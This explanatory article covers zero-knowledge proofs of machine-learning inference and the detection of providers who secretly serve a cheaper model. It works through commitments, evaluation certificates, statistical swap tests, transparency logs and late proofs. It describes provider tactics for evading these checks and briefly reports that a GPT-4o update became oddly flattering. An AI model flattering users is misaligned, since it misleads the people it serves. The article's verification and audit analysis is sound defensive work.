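# What must still be trusted when a machine-learning provider proves its outputs: model swapping and dishonest proofs

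## What a proof of inference states

A proof of inference is a small piece of cryptographic data that a company attaches to an answer from a machine-learning model. It lets the recipient check that the answer agrees with one particular model, without seeing that model. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Research on such proofs is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers work from 2017 to 2025 and sorts it into proofs about training, proofs about testing (that a model really reached the score its owner reported) and proofs about inference. The last two matter to someone who buys answers from a model that another party runs.

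Most people who use a large model send a question to a company's servers and get back an answer that doesn't identify the model that computed it. As *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out, these customers have no guarantee that the intended model replied. The company also has a reason to cheat, since a cheaper model saves it money. If the company published the model, anyone with enough hardware could rerun the question and compare the answers, but a company that regards its model as a trade secret will not publish it. zkML lets customers check the answer without the model being published, but proving an answer takes far more computation than generating it. In measurements reported in *zkComposer* (2026), one existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments) that the model had generated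 in under a tenth of a second.

Even if the proof checks out, it establishes much less than the customer wants to know, which is whether the company supplied the model it promised and whether that model is as good as the company claimed.

### Model, circuit, keys and commitment

A neural network is a long calculation with a fixed layout and adjustable numbers. The layout, called the architecture, A, specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and which operations it uses and in what order. Training sets the adjustable numbers, called the weights, W. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. In the usual zkML arrangement, the architecture is public and the weights are secret. The provider, or prover, is the company that runs the model and produces the proofs. The user, or verifier, receives the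 answers and checks the proofs, alone or through an auditor.

A toy model is enough to show all the parts. Its architecture is y = w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The provider's secret weights are 3 and 2, so the model is y = 3a + 2b, and on the input (4, 5) it gives 22.

Proof systems work on equations, so someone must first rewrite the model as a list of them. The result is the circuit. Its arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which for present purposes means the whole numbers below some large prime, with results that wrap around when they pass it. The toy circuit has three equations:

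- w₁ · a − u = 0
- w₂ · b − v = 0
- u + v − y = 0

Here u and v are intermediate results. The user sees a = 4, b = 5 and y = 22. Only the provider knows w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2, u = 12 and v = 10. These secret values, which satisfy the equations together with the public values, are called the witness.

Real circuits have the same form but are much larger. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) translated an image classifier into equations over a field whose prime is 254 bits long. It replaced the classifier's real-valued weights with 8-bit integers and handled the non-linear functions with tables of permitted input and output pairs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) needed about 9.4 million constraints for a language model of only 250,000 weights. Most systems write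 one circuit for the whole model, but *NanoZK* (2026) describes a proof for each layer, with extra commitments that link the layers' secret intermediate values.

A one-time key generation produces two public keys from the circuit. The provider uses the proving key to make proofs, and the user needs only the verification key to check them. For that same small language model, South and colleagues list 219 gigabytes for the proving key and 4.2 kilobytes for the verification key. The verification key lets the user confirm the architecture, since a proof made for a different circuit will fail against it. It may not let the user confirm the weights. In the system that Kang and colleagues built, the setup depends on the architecture alone, so one key serves for any weights that fit the layout.

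The commitment that fills that gap is a short published value, c, which the provider computes from the weights, typically with a hash function (a function that turns any amount of data into a short string, such that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result). A good commitment is binding, so the provider cannot later pass off other weights as the ones behind c, and hiding, so c does not reveal the weights. Fiore (2024), in slides on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning, writes the commitment as a function of the secret value and a random number. Without the random number, a user could find the toy model's weights within a second by hashing (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on until the result matched c.

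Opening a commitment means revealing the weights, and the random number if there is one, from which c is computed. In Kang and colleagues' design, the provider never does this publicly. The circuit also includes the equations for computing the hash, so the weights used in the multiplications must be the same ones that are hashed.

### The statement, with and without a commitment

With these parts in place, the proved statement fits on two lines:

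> For the public architecture A, input x, output y and commitment c, the prover knows weights W such that c opens to W and A(W, x) = y.

ZKProof (2018), an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, defines a relation as a set of permissible pairs, each made of a public instance and a secret witness, and a statement as the claim that a given instance has a witness. In a proof of inference, the instance is (A, x, y, c), and the witness consists of W, whatever else is needed to open the commitment, and the intermediate results. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, use the same four public items and write the user's check as Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which takes the proof π and returns "accept" or "reject".

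Without the commitment, the toy statement is only that the prover knows two numbers w₁ and w₂ such that 4w₁ + 5w₂ = 22. The weights (3, 2) satisfy this, as do (−2, 6) and infinitely many others, which can be found by repeatedly adding 5 to the first weight and subtracting 4 from the second. Other answers are just as easy to match. The weights (2, 3) give 23, and (250, 0) give 1,000. A dishonest provider could therefore pick the answer first, find weights that produce it, and hand over a valid proof. Because such weights exist for every answer, a proof of the statement carries almost no information. A large network has billions of weights, so finding some that produce a single desired answer should be, if anything, easier.

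If c is fixed as a commitment to (3, 2), the provider can no longer choose different weights for each answer. Only 22 will pass on the input (4, 5), and only 5 will pass on (1, 1), where the weights (−2, 6) would have given 4. Every answer must be consistent with the same two weights.

It matters that the proof shows the prover "knows" the weights, and not only that they exist. A hash is perhaps 32 bytes long and the weights of a large model fill many gigabytes, so enormously many sets of weights share any given hash. Some of them almost certainly produce whatever output one likes, so the statement "weights exist that open c and give y" is close to empty again. But nobody can find a second set of weights with the same hash, so a prover who knows one set knows the one it committed to. Cryptographers make this notion of knowledge exact with an extractor, an algorithm that could recover the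 witness from any successful prover if it could run and rewind that prover's program. Gong and colleagues define acceptance by the existence of suitable weights, which is common shorthand, but when the commitment is a hash, the meaningful claim is that the prover knows them.

They also call the guarantee "commitment-relative". The proof links the answer to the weights behind c, but not to a product name, a published description or any other model outside the statement. Anchuri and colleagues make the wider point that in every scheme for checking someone else's computation, the two sides must first agree on which function the computation is supposed to evaluate. A commitment can record that agreement when the function is secret, but checking π cannot show whether the user and the provider had the same function in mind.

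### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system earns its name by having certain properties, and people tend to credit it with more than these give.

Completeness protects an honest provider by ensuring that, if the statement is true and the provider follows the rules, it can always produce a proof that an honest user accepts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to the training of language models, states this same requirement for a committed set of weights. Without completeness, a rejected proof would mean little, since an honest provider might fail the check by chance.

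Soundness protects the user because a prover with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A prover with unlimited computing power could cheat. The cryptography glossary *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)* uses the word "argument" only for systems whose soundness holds just against provers of bounded power, and zkML systems are mostly arguments in this sense, even when they are called proofs. "Negligible" is defined relative to a security parameter, commonly 128 or 256, which designers can raise to make forgery harder. These guarantees depend on a collision-resistant hash function and, in many systems, on an honest setup. zkML needs a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which adds the requirement of an extractor, so that anyone who can produce an acceptable proof must hold a witness.

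Users can easily expect too much of soundness, which concerns only whether the proved statement is true. In the earlier example, a provider who has committed to nothing proves that some weights give 1,000 on the input (4, 5). Soundness has not failed, because such weights exist. The user's only mistake was to overestimate the importance of this true statement.

A zero-knowledge proof shows the user that the statement is true and reveals nothing further about the weights. Formally, someone who knows only the public items, and not the witness, must be able to fabricate a proof that looks just like a real one. (The fabricator gets powers that a real prover lacks, such as control over the setup. Otherwise a dishonest prover could fabricate proofs the same way, and the system would not be sound.) Zero knowledge does not hide what the answers themselves reveal. A user of the toy model who has seen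 the outputs 22 for (4, 5) and 5 for (1, 1) can solve two equations for the two unknown weights and get (3, 2) without looking at a proof.

Soundness and zero knowledge are separate properties, and some systems have only one. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system for large language models that has a soundness theorem but leaks a little about the weights in every proof. The paper estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every column of the weights, so it proposes the system for models whose weights are already public.

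The systems meant to provide all three properties in a compact form are zk-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). Their proofs are succinct, meaning far smaller than the computation they concern, and non-interactive, meaning that the provider sends one message and needs no reply. A court or regulator can therefore check the same proof a year later without having taken part.

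### Two dishonest aims

South and colleagues consider a provider who may be malicious and a user who sees only answers, and they distinguish two goals a cheating provider might have.

A dishonest provider can claim a performance that no model has. For example, a company could announce a perfect score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Without a proof, it only has to publish the number. This works only with secret models, since anyone can rerun the test on a public one. To rule out such false claims, the provider can prove that it knows weights W such that the commitment c opens to W and the model A(W, ·) reaches the stated score on the whole stated test set. Such a proof, packaged for publication, is called an evaluation certificate.

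The commitment is as necessary here as before. Suppose the toy model's test set has three questions, whose correct answers are 22 for (4, 5), 5 for (1, 1) and 7 for (1, 0). Only the weights (3, 2) get the first two right, and they give 3 on the last, so no model of this architecture can score three out of three. A provider who could change weights between questions could get all three right by using (3, 2) for the first two and (7, 0) for the last, and every individual proof would be valid. A checker of such a certificate must therefore confirm that the same weight hash appears throughout.

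The other goal, which South and colleagues consider more dangerous, is to serve a different model from the one evaluated. This takes very little effort, since the provider only has to point its public interface at another model that behaves similarly enough. A normally trustworthy company might do it to cut costs. The paper also describes a hypothetical "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. A vendor tunes a model for safety and low bias, which reduces its performance. The vendor then publishes the good safety results but serves the untuned version because customers like it better.

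An evaluation certificate alone does not prevent model swapping, because the provider may answer with a model other than the certified one. A proof of inference alone is not enough either, because it ties the answer to the commitment c but does not show whether the model behind c is any good. The user needs both, with the same commitment in each. South and colleagues then promise only that the weights that produced the proved answer are the same weights that earned the published score.

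### From a valid proof to a justified belief

Suppose the user has everything the scheme can offer, which is an answer with a proof that verifies and a certificate for a good score under the same c. To conclude that "the company gave me the model it promised, and that model is as good as the company claimed", the user must still accept six premises. The claim about the model's identity requires the first five, and the claim about its quality requires all six. Only the third concerns forged proofs. If any of the others fails, the user can be wrong even when every check passes.

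1. The commitment is to the advertised model. The provider computed c, usually out of everyone's sight. If it advertised the weights (3, 2) and committed to (−2, 6), the answer 22 would verify just the same. Even the soundness theorem of *Sable* assumes that c commits to weights of a valid form, and its designers concede that with closed weights the party who computes c is the very party the user distrusts.

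2. The answer came from the committed model. The proof shows that the committed weights give y on x. What the provider's servers actually ran when the question arrived is a further fact, and so is the origin of all the answers for which nobody demanded a proof.

3. No provider can prove a false statement. This is soundness, with the mathematical assumptions and the setup on which it depends.

4. The circuit encodes the declared computation. The user checks proofs against a key made from a list of equations, and somebody wrote that list. Had the author of the toy circuit forgotten the equation for v, the provider could set v to any number and prove any answer, commitment or no commitment.

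5. The steps outside the circuit were honest. A language model's circuit does not start from the user's sentence. South and colleagues, for example, assume a public tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and feed the circuit text that has already gone through it.

6. The reported evaluation measures what matters. A provider can prove beyond reasonable doubt that its model scored 95 per cent on a test that has little to do with the user's problem. South and colleagues grant as much about their own certificates, which they call "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

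## Swapping the model when there is no proof

Model substitution means serving a model other than the advertised one without saying so. Most commercial language models come without any proof, so a customer who suspects substitution can examine little besides the returned text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns the suspicion into a hypothesis that an outsider can test. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so each prompt x gives a probability distribution over possible answers y. Let P(y | x) be the advertised model's distribution and Q(y | x) the service's. If the provider is honest, P and Q agree on the prompts that users send. If they differ on some of those prompts, the provider is running something else, such as a smaller model from the same family, one from another family, a version with extra training or a compressed copy.

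### What counts as a swap

Taken literally, this hypothesis counts some providers as having swapped the model when they haven't, because Q can change while the weights stay the same. The simplest example is a change in temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) deliberately leave temperature changes out of their tests because a provider that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them.

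Quantisation, which here means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, is harder to classify. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute, but *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts 8-bit and some 4-bit copies as legitimate ways to run a model. A commitment would settle the question, at least formally, because rounded weights are different weights and the provider would have to commit to them openly.

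An announced update is not a substitution either, because the customer knows that the name now refers to something new. Unannounced updates are harder to classify. In April 2025 users of ChatGPT noticed that OpenAI's model GPT-4o had become oddly flattering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts that OpenAI blamed a training update and withdrew it within four days, and that the model had the same name throughout. The paper doesn't count such cases as substitution, because the provider considers the product to be the same one. But someone who had evaluated GPT-4o a week earlier, like the victim of a swap, couldn't tell whether the results still applied.

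Finally, a provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model and answer the rest with the model it promised. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call this dilution. Customers whose requests go to the cheaper model still get a substitute, but dilution is much harder to detect than a complete swap.

### Motives and evidence

The obvious motive for swapping models is to save money. For example, Cai and colleagues describe a provider who advertises a Llama model with 405 billion weights but runs the one with 70 billion. A provider may also send requests to a less busy model when the advertised one is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. In a variant of the Volkswagen scenario, also described by Cai and colleagues, the provider detects well-known test questions and sends them to the advertised model, while all other requests go to a cheaper one.

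In the one well-documented case of rerouting by a developer, the motive was safety. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, automated classifiers monitor use of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of cyber-attacks and route suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that innocent work might sometimes trigger it. The policy was public, but at first only a test version of one program notified users when they were rerouted. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber reports that the tool suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon, and that logging showed GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI also had a more transparent option for suspicious requests through its programming interface (API), which could get an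 error message instead of an answer, according to a rule quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

The best evidence of swaps for profit concerns resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to well-known models in regions where the developers don't sell it, without documenting where the requests go. The study found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. It then tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers against a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model requested. At two of the services, requests for GPT-5 produced answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. LLMmap was fairly reliable in a trial with known models,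 where it flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of swaps.

The figure of 45.83 per cent does not establish a rate of fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model a service runs, but not proof, and that it doesn't establish intent. In four of the 11 mismatches, the matched model was newer or larger than the one ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, so saving money seems an unlikely motive in those cases. Gemini-2.5-flash matched correctly at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent there, compared with 83.82 per cent at Google's own service. Either the tool missed a swap or something else in those services made the answers worse. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, but three services are too few to show how common such swaps are.

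Much of the other evidence of model swapping is only suspicion. heise online's *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO* reports users' claims that the AI search company Perplexity was switching them to a cheaper model to save money. According to remio, a software vendor's blog, Perplexity's chief executive Aravind Srinivas blamed an engineering bug and said that the company sometimes used fallback models, for instance at peak demand. If this second-hand account is right, customers did get the wrong model, but Perplexity did not plan to cheat them. In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a customer of the code editor Cursor complains of silent downgrades, again without confirmation from the company.

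Some complaints are based only on asking the model its name. In *Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a post on a Google forum, a subscriber who had selected Claude Opus reports that the model identified itself as Claude Sonnet, and other users reply that models may be unable to identify themselves. Cai and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are by asking several open models identity questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about size or quantisation correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also made the check fail in most cases.

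### Comparing samples

A better test needs a reference, meaning a copy of the advertised model that the tester runs or a service that the tester trusts. The tester sends the same prompts to both and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one distribution. Cai and colleagues tried a method of this sort by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, called model equality testing. It measures the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

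> MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are answers from the reference, q and q′ are answers from the service, and E stands for the average. If the distributions are the same, an answer from the service resembles the reference answers as much as it resembles other answers from the service, and the result is close to zero.

This value will rarely be exactly zero, because small samples differ by chance. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, the tester pools all the answers, deals them at random into two new piles that differ only by chance, computes the value again, and repeats this a thousand times. If the tester reports a swap only when the original value exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the test will wrongly flag an honest service about one time in 20, which is its false-alarm rate. The test's power is the share of real swaps it catches.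 A test that can't detect swaps at all still has a power of about 0.05, because it flags that share of services by accident.

Cai and colleagues applied this test to 8-bit copies of Llama models, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. Power was higher for the larger models, but it fell to about 0.05 when one answer in five came from the copy.

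Other methods did no better against quantisation. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model identified the version correctly between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same type of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.17 per cent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84 per cent.

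These failures probably do customers little harm, since nobody can distinguish the copy from the original by its answers or its scores. However, Cai and colleagues warn that compression could affect safety or bias in ways that such tests don't measure. Coarser swaps are easier to catch, though not with every benchmark. One shadow API apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 42.93 per cent on the science test GPQA, against 44.61 for the real GPT-4o-mini. On a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44.

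A more basic difficulty is that honest services don't reproduce the reference exactly. When a model always picks the most likely token, two copies should in theory give identical answers. Using this setting, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two open models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because hardware and software differ in how they do the arithmetic. Strictly speaking, P and Q therefore differ for almost any service the tester doesn't run, and a sensitive test with enough samples will reject all such services.

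Some services also return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the provider can stop returning these probabilities at any time, and the tester needs the model's weights to know what they should be.

### Diverting only some requests

Suppose the provider sends a share ε of requests to a substitute whose distribution is R. The customer then sees the mixture

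> Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

so most of the answers are perfectly genuine. Imagine that the tester gives each answer a score for how unlike the reference it is, and averages the scores over m requests. The diversion shifts the average in proportion to ε, while the random noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of m. The number of requests therefore grows as 1/ε², and a diversion one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many requests to find.

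Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the tester can sometimes do better by counting tells, answers that the real model hardly ever gives. If the substitute gives a tell with probability q, the chance that m requests produce none is at most e^(−εqm). To keep the risk of missing the diversion below δ, the tester needs about

> m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With 10 per cent of traffic diverted, a substitute that gives itself away half the time and a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, that comes to 60 requests. At 5 per cent diverted it is 120, where the averaging method would need four times as many as before. The catch is that a single accidental tell from an honest service raises the alarm. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent over 60 requests, the real model must give such an answer less than once in 1,200 requests. Two closely related models may have no tells that are so clear.

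Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, detects a swapped model by the biases in its random strings. It asks the model for coin flips or random digits, and a classifier trained on labelled samples scores how untypical each string is of the reference model. They tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of an advertised model and a substitute, they mixed real answers from the two. With 30 per cent of requests diverted to the substitute and 80 requests per test, IRIS detected the swap with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017.

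That average covers only the 218 pairs that the researchers judged distinguishable enough. Many of the 54 excluded pairs are close relatives, including smaller models from the same family that a provider might well substitute to save money. The test questions are also recognisable. Few customers ask for strings of random digits, so a provider could try to spot these requests and send them to the real model.

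Zhang, Zhang and Qin also compared hosts that all offered the same open model through OpenRouter, and IRIS could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in quantisation and in the low-level code that runs the model. The outputs did differ, but a customer who took each detection as evidence of a swapped model would be accusing hosts that had not swapped it.

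To deal with this, Mei and colleagues built API-TAIL, which tests whether any legitimate way of running the advertised model could have produced the answers, rather than whether they match one reference. The tester needs the model's weights and runs it locally to find the probability of each returned token. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For each answer, the tester adds up the surprise of its tokens, subtracts the total the model would produce on average, and divides by the standard deviation to get a score z. The advertised model would very rarely write an answer with z above 3.

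Legitimate changes to settings such as temperature tend to shift all the scores together. The tester therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero and recalculates them at that temperature. Answers from another model stay surprising after this correction, so the tester counts the scores still above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found the count that an honest batch exceeds only 5 per cent of the time under each one, and adopted the largest. For batches of 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8.

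The researchers tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, at 26 ordinary endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one host) that they took to be honest. The method flagged no endpoint in more than 6.9 per cent of tests. They then simulated a provider who diverts 10 per cent of requests, or about 20 answers in a batch of 200, to one of several real substitutes. The method's power, meaning its chance of detecting the diversion, was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request settings. Two older tests, including model equality testing, had no power on short answers once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

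All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the first model. With short answers from one host, the test's power to detect it was 0.33 at 200 requests and 0.62 at 400. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, the power never rose above 0.07, even when a quarter of the traffic was diverted. A provider would presumably save little by serving an older model of the same size, so missing this swap may matter less for fraud than for a customer who needs the new version.

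The IRIS and API-TAIL results both come from mixtures that the researchers made themselves, and neither paper reports catching a commercial provider diverting a share of its traffic. API-TAIL also depends on a good list of the settings that an honest provider might use. Qwen's developer runs its own endpoint with a penalty on repeated words, and when the researchers removed such penalties from the list, the test flagged that endpoint 26.9 per cent of the time. The test also flagged a host that openly adds its own standing instructions to every prompt, in 79 per cent of trials with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

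### No reference for closed models

Everything so far assumes that the tester has a trustworthy reference. API-TAIL cannot be used on a closed model, because nobody outside the company has the weights. A reseller can still be tested against the developer's official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where even its stable errors help to identify it. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 attempted substitutions and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest endpoints.

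When the developer is the suspect, users have no trusted reference to compare the official service with. A user could save answers from the first day and compare later ones with them, but that wouldn't reveal a model that was wrong from the start. If the answers did change, the user would still have to work out why. Ristea and Mavroudis examined the most detailed clue that OpenAI gave its customers, a code attached to each response that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, 11,600 times each. They received between 37 and 223 different codes per name, even for names with a fixed date, which customers take to mean a frozen version.

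This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights. The company hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and a large fleet of servers with different hardware and software could produce the same pattern. A customer may therefore be unable to tell routine maintenance from a swapped model. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a dishonest provider could also tune a new model to give the old answers to the questions it expects testers to ask.

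With a proof of inference, the user checks each answer against the commitment, so they don't need to have a reference copy, collect hundreds of answers or choose a false-alarm rate. The main alternative is secure hardware that signs a report of the code it runs, which Cai and colleagues favour because it slows the service so little. Both methods require the provider's cooperation. If the provider refuses, the user has only the statistical tests, which can miss some swaps.

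## Commitments, late proofs and random audits

The commitment c blocks a swap only if the same value appears in the evaluation certificate and in every later proof. Suppose a provider has published a certificate for the toy weights (3, 2) but wants to answer with (3, 0), which saves one of the two multiplications. If it proves the answer under a commitment to (3, 0), that commitment differs from the one in the certificate. If it copies the certificate's commitment into the proof but still computes with (3, 0), it can't complete the proof, because the hash inside the circuit won't match.

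This protection depends on someone comparing the proof's commitment with the announced one. With a verification key like that of Kang and colleagues, which isn't tied to particular weights, a proof for (3, 0) also verifies, and only the hash reveals the swap. *NanoZK* makes the comparison the first step of verification, and the user's software rejects the proof if the two commitments differ. But the software takes the announced commitment as an input, so the user must first obtain it.

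### What binding does not settle

Binding stops the provider from opening one commitment to two sets of weights, but the provider can still publish two commitments, or publish one too late.

A commitment restricts only the answers that come after it, so a provider who could commit after seeing the question could still use any model. The customer also needs to know whose commitment it is. A reseller who serves GLM-4-9B under the name GPT-5 could commit to GLM-4-9B, label the commitment "GPT-5" and attach a valid proof to every answer. To rule this out, the customer would need OpenAI's signature on the commitment.

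A provider can also show different commitments to different people. If b is always 0 in the test set, the weights (3, 2) and (3, 0) both get full marks, so the provider can make a valid certificate for each. It gives a regulator the commitment to (3, 2) and gives the public the commitment to (3, 0). The regulator examines the (3, 2) model closely and approves it. Each customer's proofs match the certificate that the customer holds, so nobody notices the difference until a customer and the regulator compare commitments.

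Honest providers change their models too. New weights need a new commitment, and the old certificate doesn't apply to them. If the company's website shows only the current commitment, customers can't distinguish a routine update from a swap to a cheaper model, and someone disputing an answer from six months ago can't tell which commitment applied then. A useful record would list every commitment under a model name, the dates it was in force, and its certificate. With such a record, outsiders could have seen that GPT-4o's weights changed in April 2025, but not that the new version would flatter people.

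A public log can hold this record. Major web browsers rely on such logs in a system called Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates, the files that link a website to its encryption key. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. It signs and dates this last hash, called the root. To show a customer that a commitment is among a million entries, the operator sends about 20 hashes, which the customer uses to recompute the root. A similarly short list of hashes shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

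A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show a different root to each audience, so customers, regulators and independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. This is easier than comparing commitments for each model, since one root covers the whole log. The provider in the example could still register both (3, 2) and (3, 0), but anyone who looked up the model's name would find two entries and could ask why. The log fixes which commitment the provider claimed for a model and when, but it doesn't prove that the claim was true. How well others can check the claim depends greatly on whether the weights are public.

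Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, compute the commitment and compare it with c. They must repeat the provider's conversion. The circuit that Kang and colleagues built, for example, uses 8-bit integers and a hash function chosen because it is efficient to write as equations, so its hash won't match the ordinary checksum on a download page. If the commitment includes a random number, the provider must publish that too. Once the values match, the customer knows exactly which model c refers to. South and colleagues note that an openly released model doesn't need the privacy features, and that their software can leave out the secrecy and the hashing to save time.

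When the weights are secret, the customer can connect c only to the provider's own statements. The customer can tell that a certificate and a later answer involve the same weights, but not whether the company's engineers know those weights by the advertised name, or what else the weights may contain. An independent auditor could inspect the weights in confidence and sign c, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit system in which the provider commits to the claimed model when it launches the service, and every later audit measures how far the service departs from the committed model. Without an independent inspection of the weights, a provider who committed to a smaller model at launch and then served it faithfully would pass every audit.

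### Predict, then prove

Few customers would wait for a proof before reading an answer. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove a single inference of their language model of 250,000 weights. They therefore propose that providers "predict, then prove". The provider returns the answer at once, keeps the data needed to build the witness, and delivers the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterwards. Because the whole text exists by then, the provider can prove all the tokens in parallel. It can save more computation by proving only the answers that customers challenge.

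South and colleagues concede that the delay weakens the guarantee. A late proof shows that the provider has weights that match the commitment c and give output y on input x, but not that those weights produced y when the customer asked.

In the toy model, the committed weights (3, 2) and the substitute weights (3, 0), which need less computation, both give 3 on the input (1, 0). The provider can answer 3 with the substitute weights, wait to see whether the customer wants a proof, and only then load the committed weights and make a valid one. On (4, 5), the substitute weights give 12 and the committed weights give 22, so the provider cannot prove its answer. Late proofs therefore reveal a swapped model only when the swap makes an answer wrong.

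South and colleagues consider this a slight weakness. They argue that if the provider proves enough varied answers, customers can be confident that the served model has the same properties as the committed one. That seems fair for someone who only wants correct answers, since the same answer is equally useful whichever weights produced it. It is less satisfactory for a customer who has paid for the larger model, or for a hospital that has to document which approved software assessed a patient. The problem largely disappears if the provider must eventually prove every answer, because it then has to run the committed weights on every input and saves nothing by running other weights first. Coincidences matter when customers demand proofs only occasionally, which is all that is practical for large models at present.

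Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by having the provider commit to the scores behind its answer as well as the answer itself. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might choose. The provider records these scores while serving the request and returns a commitment to them along with the text. This takes about a kilobyte per token. If an audit follows, the provider must prove how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model computes for the same text. Two models often pick the same token with different scores, so a matching answer no longer protects a provider who used the wrong model. Guo and colleagues argue that a provider who wants to save money does best to record the scores it really computed, because it could learn the committed model's scores only by running that more expensive model.

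A late proof also requires an agreed record of the question and the answer. Otherwise either side could later lie about what the answer was. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes such a record for models that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The customer and the provider first generate random numbers together, so that neither can choose them later. The customer signs the question and the random numbers, the provider signs those and its answer, and the customer sends a hash of all three to an auditor. If an audit later fails, each side can produce the other's signature, and the auditor can work out who cheated. Customers wait about a quarter of a second for this, whereas an earlier system would have needed around nine minutes to prove one answer from a sizeable image classifier.

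In the protocol from Kang and colleagues' paper, the customer deposits a hash of each question and answer with an escrow service, a neutral party that also holds both sides' money. The provider checks the hashes of the questions, but in the listed steps it doesn't confirm the hash that includes the answer, so a dishonest customer could apparently deposit a false hash and win the dispute.

### The chance of catching a cheat

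Suppose the provider diverts a share q of requests to a substitute, the customer audits each request with probability a, and a diverted answer fails its audit with probability d. A request exposes the provider only if the provider diverts it, the customer audits it and the answer fails. If these events are independent, the chance is aqd per request. The provider gets through n requests undetected with probability (1 − aqd)ⁿ, so the customer's chance of catching it at least once is

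> 1 − (1 − aqd)ⁿ

If a provider diverts one in ten of 1,000 requests and one in a hundred are audited at random, the chance of catching it at least once is 63 per cent, assuming every diverted answer fails its audit. If only one in ten diverted answers would fail, the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

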